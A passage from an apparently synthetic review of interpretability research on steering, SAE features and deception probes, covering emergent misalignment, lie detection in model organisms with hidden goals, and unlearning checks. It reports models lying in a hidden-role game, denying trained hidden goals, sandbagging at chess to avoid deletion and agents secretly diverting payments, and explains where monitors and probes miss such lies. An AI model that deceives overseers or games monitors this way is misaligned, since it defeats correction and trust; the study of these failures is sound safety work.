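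The direction d = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) combines the disconnected and dormant units and leaves out the working one. Suppose the network runs on x = 1, and we replace the value along d with the value it takes when x = 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected unit supplied the information, and the swap passed it to the dormant unit, which the network never otherwise uses. The test therefore makes d seem to carry the input to the output when it does not.

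The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". They trained one direction in an MLP layer (a block of neurons) and another in the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), so that patching along either one would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the other order. To test for the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights, then patched again.

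| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

*A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.*

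Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of that direction that cannot normally affect the output, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Patching along a second residual stream direction, derived from how later components divide their attention between the two names, produced a fall of 111.5%.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats these cases as facts about how networks distribute information. It applies the same test to h₃, the working unit in the three-unit network. Without the part that the output weights ignore, the direction for h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect, so swapping in the value for x = 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This direction therefore fails the test, although it is the one that everyone agrees is genuine.

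Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. In their view, an intervention that flips 4% of answers has found nothing, and in their own work they routinely see much higher rates, such as 85%. The other measure, of how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one, can show a large effect when behaviour hasn't changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure because several components often share a task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues object more strongly to a further experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. They expect that such directions would not work for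 other facts.

Neither side could settle how often interventions work through the wrong pathway, because nobody knew the right pathway in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to find out whether a successful intervention had depended on them. The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the direction. On a task in which the model picks "he" or "she", they used gradient descent to find a direction that gave the right answers. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, between 81% and 100% of this direction's successes relied mainly on those pathways.

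Checking whether the altered activation looks natural did not help identify interventions that succeeded by the wrong route. On the same task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the wrong-route successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers worked better, and in GPT-2 it cut the proportion of successes that used the wrong route from nearly all to under 5%.

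In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem may be uncommon in practice, but the check can miss cases. On planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual. Liu and Chen also found suspicious cases in one unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred the search from the most obvious directions. Directions found by optimising for the desired effect therefore need the most care. Picking the feature that steers best out of thousands is also such a search, although Liu and Chen did not test it.

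### Searching for the causes of misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) uses SAE features to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared a model before and after such training, selected the features whose activity had changed most, and steered with them. They named the feature that pushed the original model furthest towards misalignment "toxic persona". They based the name on what the model wrote when they amplified the feature and on the inputs that activated it. The feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responded to jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round safety training) that ask the model to play a different character.

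The features that change most during training aren't necessarily the ones that cause the misbehaviour, and the comparison requires two closely related models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a way of ranking features that uses only one. They start from pairs of answers that the model gave to the same prompt, one bad and one good. For each feature, they ask how much less likely an answer would become if they mean-ablated the feature while the model reads the prompt. Their SAEs typically have about 2 million features, so running the experiment for each one would take too long. They estimate the result from the gradient g, which measures how the answer's loss (its negative log probability) responds to small changes in the activation:

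δ = −(g · d)((x − x̄) · d)

x̄ is the average activation over many prompts. Suppose g · d = −0.2 for the bad answer, and the feature's value is 3 on this prompt and 1 on average. Then δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so ablating the feature should raise the loss by about 0.4 and make the bad answer about a third less likely. If δ is only 0.1 for the good answer to the same prompt, the difference of 0.3 suggests that the feature promotes the bad answer more than the good one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these differences over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the two values, which isn't always true, so they used it only to choose candidates and then steered with the top 100.

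They tried the method on two problems. The first was a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained to give inaccurate health information, and the second was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. In each case they turned features down in the misbehaving model and up in a separate, well-behaved one, and compared the effects with the typical range for random features. For the first problem, GPT-5 graded the steered answers for misalignment. With the new ranking, they found more features that could steer the behaviour in either direction than with a ranking by change in activity, and these features had a larger average effect. This was true for both problems.

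The same feature ranked first on both lists. Amplifying it had the largest effect of any candidate, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because it made the model's writing aggressive and incendiary, but in ordinary text it was most active on long political arguments. The experiment is good evidence that the feature can cause both problems, but an alarm based on it would probably go off on heated policy debates. The judge's reaction to an inflammatory tone may also account for some of the increase in misalignment.

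*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a partial replication of the earlier OpenAI study on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained both models on bad medical advice and took the 200 features most similar to the resulting change in activations. They steered with each feature while the model answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet. They then hand-picked ten features per model that seemed relevant to misalignment. The features' labels included manipulation, fictional villains and sarcasm. One of Llama's ten was a feature for nonsense. When a user asked how to make money quickly, steering with this feature made the model suggest folding a paper clip 17 times.

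Ablating the ten features in a single layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers and left the answers coherent. The rate did not fall to zero, so the features explain only part of the behaviour. The researchers compared the ten features with 100 random ones, but only by how much training had strengthened them. As a control for the ablation, they would have needed to remove ten random features in the same way. They were surprised that Llama's ten features also became considerably stronger after training on good data. A rise in "misaligned persona" features after training therefore does not by itself show that the model has become misaligned.

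### Features that steer but do not detect

Steering uses an SAE feature's decoder direction, but the encoder determines when the feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), by an independent researcher, tests whether the two agree, mainly in a toy model that compresses 32 artificial concepts into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the SAE feature whose decoder direction matched best, then presented the concept by itself 500 times. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active, compared with 2 in a good one.

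The figure of 17 overstates the problem, because only one of those features met Bal's standard for a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. When he repeated the work with settings that made the results reproducible, 3 of the 18 features that met the standard in the poor SAE were never active, as were 2 of 22 in the good one. The two in the good SAE were never active even though their directions matched almost perfectly (0.9997 and 0.9998).

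This happened because the toy model had stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along the same line. Suppose one concept is stored as d and another as −d, and the SAE has learned a single feature with direction d. The encoder outputs max(0, x · d), so it gives 1 for the first concept but 0 for the second, where the dot product is −1. Steering by −d still adds the second concept to the activation. In the good SAE, this moved the second concept 203 times as much as the other concepts on average in one pair and 310 times as much in the other, although ablating the feature had no effect. A developer could use such a feature to control the second concept, but a monitor reading it would miss that concept.

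These rates come from a toy model and a single run per SAE, so they don't indicate how common the problem is in production models. Bal also examined a public SAE for GPT-2 small with prompts for 83 concepts. Only seven had a match that met a looser standard, and one of the matched features was never active. The check takes very little compute because it only requires running the encoder on examples of the concept. Bal recommends validating each feature for the direction in which someone will use it, and repeating the tests whenever the SAE is retrained.

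### Stating the assumptions

Every causal claim about a model rests on assumptions that the experiment doesn't test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the data single out one causal explanation. Economists do this when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. A causal claim based on patching, for example, requires that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Attributing behaviour to a single SAE feature requires that the SAE's dictionary divides activations up as the model does, rather than in one of many other equally good ways. Lin and Liu cite work in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same model.

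They propose that a paper should:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. test each core assumption, or say what would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on identification assumptions. Five used a measure such as the size of an ablation's effect as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, and only one person assessed them. Two people assessed a second sample of 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one, and they often disagreed about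 whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The audit therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how widespread it is. The proposal doesn't depend on the counts, because a reader who knows what an experiment assumes can at least look for cases where those assumptions fail. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a three-stage procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the claimed mechanism, register it publicly and test it on models they haven't examined. They then intervene, with controls and a dose-response analysis. Finally, they check whether the claim holds in new conditions without retuning. Bugaud applied this to a mechanism in small recurrent networks. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300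 new networks, and the intervention broke the mechanism in all 393 cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet the thresholds set in advance, which suggests that the procedure filters out weak claims. It is harder to apply to a production language model because nobody can train 300 new copies of it, but researchers could still register predictions about new prompts.

Testing many features creates a further statistical problem. If 100 features have no real effect and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about five will pass. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, invites statisticians to develop corrections for experiments that screen thousands of neurons, and notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats each combination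 of an input and an intervention as one draw from a population, and estimates the average effect with statistical guarantees. Its tests on GPT-2 small and an image classifier showed that results can depend on which interventions the experimenter samples. A guarantee about the average therefore covers only the interventions in that population, and if those are unnatural, collecting more data won't fix the problem.

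### When a monitor can rely on correlation

Developers need causal evidence if they steer a model, for example to stop it noticing that it is being tested. Auditors need it if they report that a feature caused a model to lie. A monitor can work without causal evidence, because a feature that is active on lies and inactive on honest answers can raise useful alarms even if it has no effect on what the model says.

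The correlation may depend on something that can change. Joshi and colleagues note that a layer's activations may predict refusals only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. Suppose a monitor detects lies using a feature that actually responds to a pushy tone. The feature is active on 90% of lies told in that tone and 10% of lies told calmly. If 90% of the lies in the test set are pushy, the monitor's recall is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The developer then trains the model to be more polite, and only 20% of its lies are now pushy. Recall falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. The model lies as often as before, but the operator sees fewer alarms and may wrongly conclude that it lies less.

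An operator can use causal evidence to anticipate such a failure. If removing the feature leaves the rate of lying unchanged, the model can probably lie without it, and the operator should find out what else the feature depends on. But a feature that causes lies may still miss those the model produces in another way, and the provocative feature suggests that a strong cause can be a poor detector. Fresh labelled examples are therefore more useful to an operator than a steering result. They need to come from the model now in use and include cases that break the likely link between pushiness and lying, such as calm lies and pushy honest answers. The operator needs a new set after every change to the model, the SAE or the kind of traffic.

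## Do deception labels and probes hold up when models actually deceive?

A deception feature's label usually comes from texts about deception, not from cases in which the model deceives. Researchers train probes on examples of lying, but mostly simple ones they have staged. Labeled features and probes both did badly in several tests on other kinds of lies, although the newest probes do much better on some of them.

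### Silent features in a hidden-role game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret teams. They gave each model an invented record of the early rounds that made the model the hidden leader of the Fascist team. The other players then demanded to know which team it was on. A rule forbade lying, but the next president could pardon a liar, so lying was the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once. In a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties, all six models tested also lied at least once.

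The researchers then examined a Gemma model's lies with GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

Steering did not stop the deception either. The researchers tried more than 100 features with deception-related labels on Llama 3.3 70B, which was playing the Slugmaster. It kept claiming to be a snail even when they turned these features down as far as the software allowed. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the software could at least suppress a topic.

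These results are a reason to be cautious about labels, but they don't measure how often labels fail. The researchers ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and describe their findings as "preliminary". The main text gives no recall or false-positive rate for any feature. It is unclear whether a model playing a game of bluff represents its answer as deception. If it doesn't, a deception feature that stays inactive during the game isn't necessarily mislabeled.

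DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, SAE activations clearly separated the cases where Llama made the trade from those where it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may therefore distinguish trading from refusing rather than deception from honesty, and an operator can see whether a model traded without looking inside it.

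### An early probe and its threshold

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) introduced one of the first probes for strategic deception. According to Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt it, the training data combine the beginnings of simple factual statements with system prompts that call for either honesty or deception. A linear probe is trained to distinguish the honesty prompts from the deception prompts using the activations in a single layer. The score for a new answer is the average of the probe's readings over the answer's tokens, and the threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary chatbot answers.

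The Apollo researchers reported a recall of at least 96% at this threshold, which is high for a probe trained on such simple data. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of each answer's average score. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on the Roleplaying test set from 96% to 73.2%.

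The correction changes how many lies an operator would catch, but not the probe's AUROC. The false-positive rate comes from ordinary chat, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest character in a roleplay.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) later found that similar probes can transfer well to one new dataset and badly to another. Three of the five probes it compared had a perfect AUROC on new examples of the kind they had trained on. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the unfamiliar AI Liar dataset. On Roleplaying, the best reached only 0.706, while Apollo's probe on Llama 3.3 70B had scored 0.964.

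The paper suggests two reasons. In both the training data and AI Liar, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs, but in Roleplaying the deception is in what the model writes. Apollo's probe may also have benefited from reading a larger model.

### Different types of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, was designed to test detectors across several types of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes four of its datasets, which differ in what the model has a belief about and why it lies:

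- *Convincing Game:* the model has instructions to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- *Gender Secret:* a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies it.
- *Harm-Pressure Choice:* the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biology or cybersecurity when the user has a harmful purpose.
- *Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report:* the model lies about its own knowledge in a harmful context.

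Kretschmar and colleagues tested Apollo's probe and a method that doesn't read activations. The second method asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, then classifies the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". Both methods performed close to chance in many settings.

Wrong labels may explain some of the failures on Harm-Pressure Choice. Cooney and colleagues had another model check that dataset's labels. In the samples from Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. The checking model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues don't know how much the label errors affected the results. Label errors in this dataset don't explain the failures on the others.

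Baseline probes also performed poorly in a July 2026 contest inspired by Liars' Bench, which covered three model families, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. The organisers' three probes had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64, while a language model that only read the conversations reached 0.76. A team from EleutherAI, a research organisation, later ran five of its own linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but gave lies significantly lower deception scores than honest answers on at least one other. On such a dataset, an operator who reviewed the highest scores first would have started with the honest answers.

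The team's best text-only method reached an AUROC of 0.926. With access to the model's internals, the team raised this to 0.945, mostly by asking the model to judge its own conversation and reading the probabilities of its answer. The team used one linear probe, and only on conversations that involved tools and contained no factual claims to check.

### Training on more types of lie

If probes fail because their training data are too narrow, more varied data might help. Hopkins and colleagues tested this idea, but their detectors were language models fine-tuned to answer the question "Did you lie?", so their results are not directly about activation probes.

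The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings from eight families of models. The models produced the lies themselves, under pressure. In one setting, a model playing chess learned that it would be deleted if its rating rose too high, and they checked whether it chose a worse move. In another, a star beside an option led models to pick a wrong answer, which they then justified without mentioning the star.

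The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. This suggests the detectors had learned the features of each setting rather than something the lies have in common.

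A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 with simple prompting and no training. Models also did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may avoid breaking character during a roleplay.

The finding is less certain because some of the labels may be wrong. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each setting, about 25% of the labels changed, including 46% for the type in which models favour text presented as their own. GPT-5's verdicts matched those of a human annotator in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of lie, but the annotator checked at most ten examples of each.

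Some of the "lies" may also occur because the model cannot report why it made its choice. A model that follows the star may have no access to the cause of that choice when it writes the explanation. It would then be inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one, and training on its answers could not teach it to report the actual cause.

### Lies about hidden goals

An auditor would most like to know whether a model is hiding a goal. To study this, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each has a trained behaviour that it denies, such as inventing citations about AI safety or getting maths questions wrong in English.

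They tested Apollo's probe, the unrelated-questions method and their own probe, Did-You-Lie. Did-You-Lie is trained on conversations in which a model answers a question about a famous city, sometimes falsely, and is then asked whether it lied. The probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". The table compares the detectors on lies that the prompt called for and lies from the model organisms. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

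| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

*Balanced accuracies are medians.*

At its chosen threshold, Apollo's probe did little better than guessing, but it still scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. It therefore failed partly because a threshold based on ordinary chat didn't suit these conversations. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that same reasoning to select the lies.

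To find the cause of the drop, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions they had used to create the gender organisms. Apollo's probe did no better than chance on this model either, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether or not the model had been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

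### The FIBS probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on some of the same model organisms. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts include a knowing falsehood. Nearly all the lies contradict something in the transcript or a well-known fact. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added follow-up question and a true or false reply.

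They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The simplest averages six linear probes. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small neural network with roughly 7 to 8 million parameters that combines information across layers and tokens. When testing a probe, the researchers usually add a follow-up question and supply both possible replies:

contrast = s(transcript + "Yes") − s(transcript + "No")

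Here s is the probe's score, and the question might be "Did you respond truthfully?" Suppose s is 0.8 with "Yes" and 0.3 with "No". The contrast of 0.5 suggests that "Yes" is the lie, so the original answer was probably false. If a tense topic raises both scores by 0.1, the contrast stays the same.

One test uses a model organism that recommends a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denies having this goal. A second organism does not have the goal, so its denials are true. With the written reasoning removed, the two organisms' transcripts have the same structure. The axial probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%.

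Giving honest and deceptive replies identical wording doesn't always rule out a shortcut. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, in which Gemma said it didn't know the answer. Gemma knew the answer to half of them. Language models that read only the text could still partly distinguish the false denials from the true ones (AUROC 0.66 to 0.76), apparently because models tend to know the same facts. This shortcut would not reveal which model has a secret commercial goal.

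A further test makes it less likely that the probe instead picked up some other difference between the two organisms. The Bird Labs organism has its goal only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. When the prompt says "free", the model doesn't recommend the company, and its denial is true. At a threshold that flags 2% of honest answers, the same probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones.

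Results were weaker for the seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues. The next table compares the axial probe with self-report, which uses the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 2%.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
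| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
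| Gets maths wrong in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

Median recall was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report, so overall the probe did about as well on these organisms as the model's own answer probabilities. But the two methods did well on different organisms, so an auditor could use both.

The probes had a clearer advantage with agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. In one test environment, an agent might be asked to pay a user's friends while secretly sending money to someone else. After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. Their strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two such environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model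 flagged more of the steps after the secret task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

### Why did these probes do better?

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the model organisms the two studies share. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different questions and honest answers. The axial probe also read the model's written reasoning, which revealed the goal in these cases.

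Model scale can't explain this gap, since both studies used Qwen models of the same size, but it may explain some of the older failures. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models and found that all their detectors tended to work better on more capable ones, though only for prompted lies. The FIBS probes were also much weaker on the smallest model in each family. Detectors also have little to find if a model lacks accurate information about its own behaviour. This may have affected several earlier studies that relied on Llama 3.3 70B, which wrongly confessed to four hidden behaviours in 17.5–20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models.

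The amount of training data mattered more than its variety, at least for agents. AUROC still rose slightly when the training set grew from 39,000 examples to the full set. With 39,000 examples, using all 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average by at most 0.005. Hopkins and colleagues also gained nothing from combining datasets. However, most of the FIBS sources share the follow-up format, so they may be less varied than one would expect from 28 sources. The researchers didn't run this comparison on hidden goals.

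**Probe capacity** seems to have mattered in some tests but not others. On the hidden-goal denials in the table, all four kinds of probe had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91, so a large network wasn't necessary. In the direct comparison with Did-You-Lie, linear probes reading one of the four deeper layers reached only 0.74–0.86. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute 0.09 to 0.21 of the gap to the probe's design, depending on the layer. For agents running on Kimi K3, the axial probe scored 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89.

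The definition made the training labels more accurate because Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't have to judge intent. They estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong, though that estimate depends on another model's judgement. By contrast, Hopkins and colleagues had to revise a quarter of their labels, which suggests that some earlier detectors learned from mislabelled examples.

### What remains artificial

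The agents' system prompts told them to pursue the secret task and described them as penetration testers helping to check safety systems, so the agents didn't decide to deceive anyone. Many of the Qwen agents even mentioned the task or the test in their visible messages. An agent that acts on its own goal might have different activations.

The organisms are also artificial because researchers trained their goals into them and kept only the lies they could identify from the written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues caution that lying could arise at any stage of a real model's training and might then look different inside the model. The recall figures in the table also use a threshold based on each organism's honest answers, which an auditor examining an unknown model wouldn't have.

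The probe did worst on the maths organism, catching only 5% of its lies, but it is hard to tell whether the probe or the test is at fault. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the organism often doesn't believe it underperforms. When they put an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but the example also adds evidence to the transcript, which makes the test more like the probe's training data.

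The most natural test used a behaviour the researchers hadn't created, the false answers that models developed in China sometimes give to politically sensitive questions. On 90 such questions, every FIBS probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the labels, and it judged whether answers were false, not what the models believed. The researchers kept only the clearest cases, leaving out 81–92% of each model's answers. Each model's truthful answers came from 2 to 22 questions, so a probe could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising a question's topic.

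## How do labels for hazardous knowledge, sycophancy and reward hacking fare?

A test of a lie detector has to rule out roleplay, honest mistakes and reflexes. Other safety labels need different checks because each concept can be confused with different things. A "biological weapons" feature may respond to biology in general, a "sycophancy" feature to any kind of agreement, and a "reward hacking" feature to talk about cheating.

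### What a "bioweapons" label could mean

Examples of hazardous knowledge usually combine a dangerous topic, dangerous information, a user with a harmful purpose and a model that refuses. In ordinary use, these four features don't always occur together, as four invented exchanges show.

| Exchange | Biology topic | Dangerous detail in the reply | Harmful purpose | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks how long pneumonia takes to clear, and the model answers | Yes | No | No | No |
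| A student asks which treaty bans biological weapons, and the model refuses | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A user says they want to make people ill, and the model refuses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker presents a specialist question as coursework, and the model answers in full | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A feature that tracks the topic is active in all four. A misuse monitor must detect the harmful purpose, while an auditor who wants to know what the model could teach an attacker looks for the dangerous detail.

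In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared two kinds of classifier for separating harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. One read the raw activations in a model's middle layer, and the other read the SAE features computed from them. The researchers trained both on synthetic prompts and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

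On the synthetic test sets, the features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, provided the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On a "human" test set, raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than the features. The researchers thought using the highest values might have made the classifier overfit to synthetic data, since it gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

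The feature classifier had a clearer advantage over the raw-activation classifier on prompts that were translated into other languages or encoded, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. Writing a harmless question about the after-effects of pneumonia in shorthand spelling also changed the raw-activation classifier's label but not the feature classifier's.

Because SAE features have readable meanings, the researchers could see what the classifier relied on. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting. It appeared in 10–15% of prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones. When the researchers removed it and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic sets but stayed the same on the human set. The classifier had partly learned how harmless requests happened to look in the synthetic data. A fairer test would give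 harmful and harmless prompts the same formatting.

These classifiers combine many features, with weights fitted to labelled examples, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a single feature labelled "bioweapons" would work as an alarm.

### Detectors without labelled examples

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons in open-weight models can detect harmful text without further training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and its contribution to the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful for monitoring a harm when nobody has yet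 collected examples of it.

It is surprising that single neurons work at all, since many respond to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by the same researchers, argues that a neuron looks less confusing when one examines what it adds to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

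One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its automated description, which covers only when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John. Someone who chose this neuron to detect hacking because it was active on a prompt about password cracking could get false alarms on prompts about the Gospels.

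### Hidden or removed?

Developers can also try to make a model forget dangerous material, which is called unlearning, and then check the result with a quiz. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity material and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The quiz has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

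This test shows that a model can score low and still know the answer. It doesn't show how much practical help the models could give, since a model can rank an answer first without being able to explain it. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study that reached a similar result by changing the questions and using strategic prompts.

In 2026, Anthropic trained a model to store its knowledge of four dual-use subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, in separate modules. Deleting a module removed the ability about as effectively as never training on that material. Restoring the knowledge by training on a small amount of malicious data was about as hard as it was for a model whose developers had filtered the data from the start. This kind of relearning test provides better ground truth than a quiz, because a model that regains a skill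 from very little data probably never lost it. An auditor should be just as wary of treating an inactive "cybersecurity" feature as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Harmfulness and refusal

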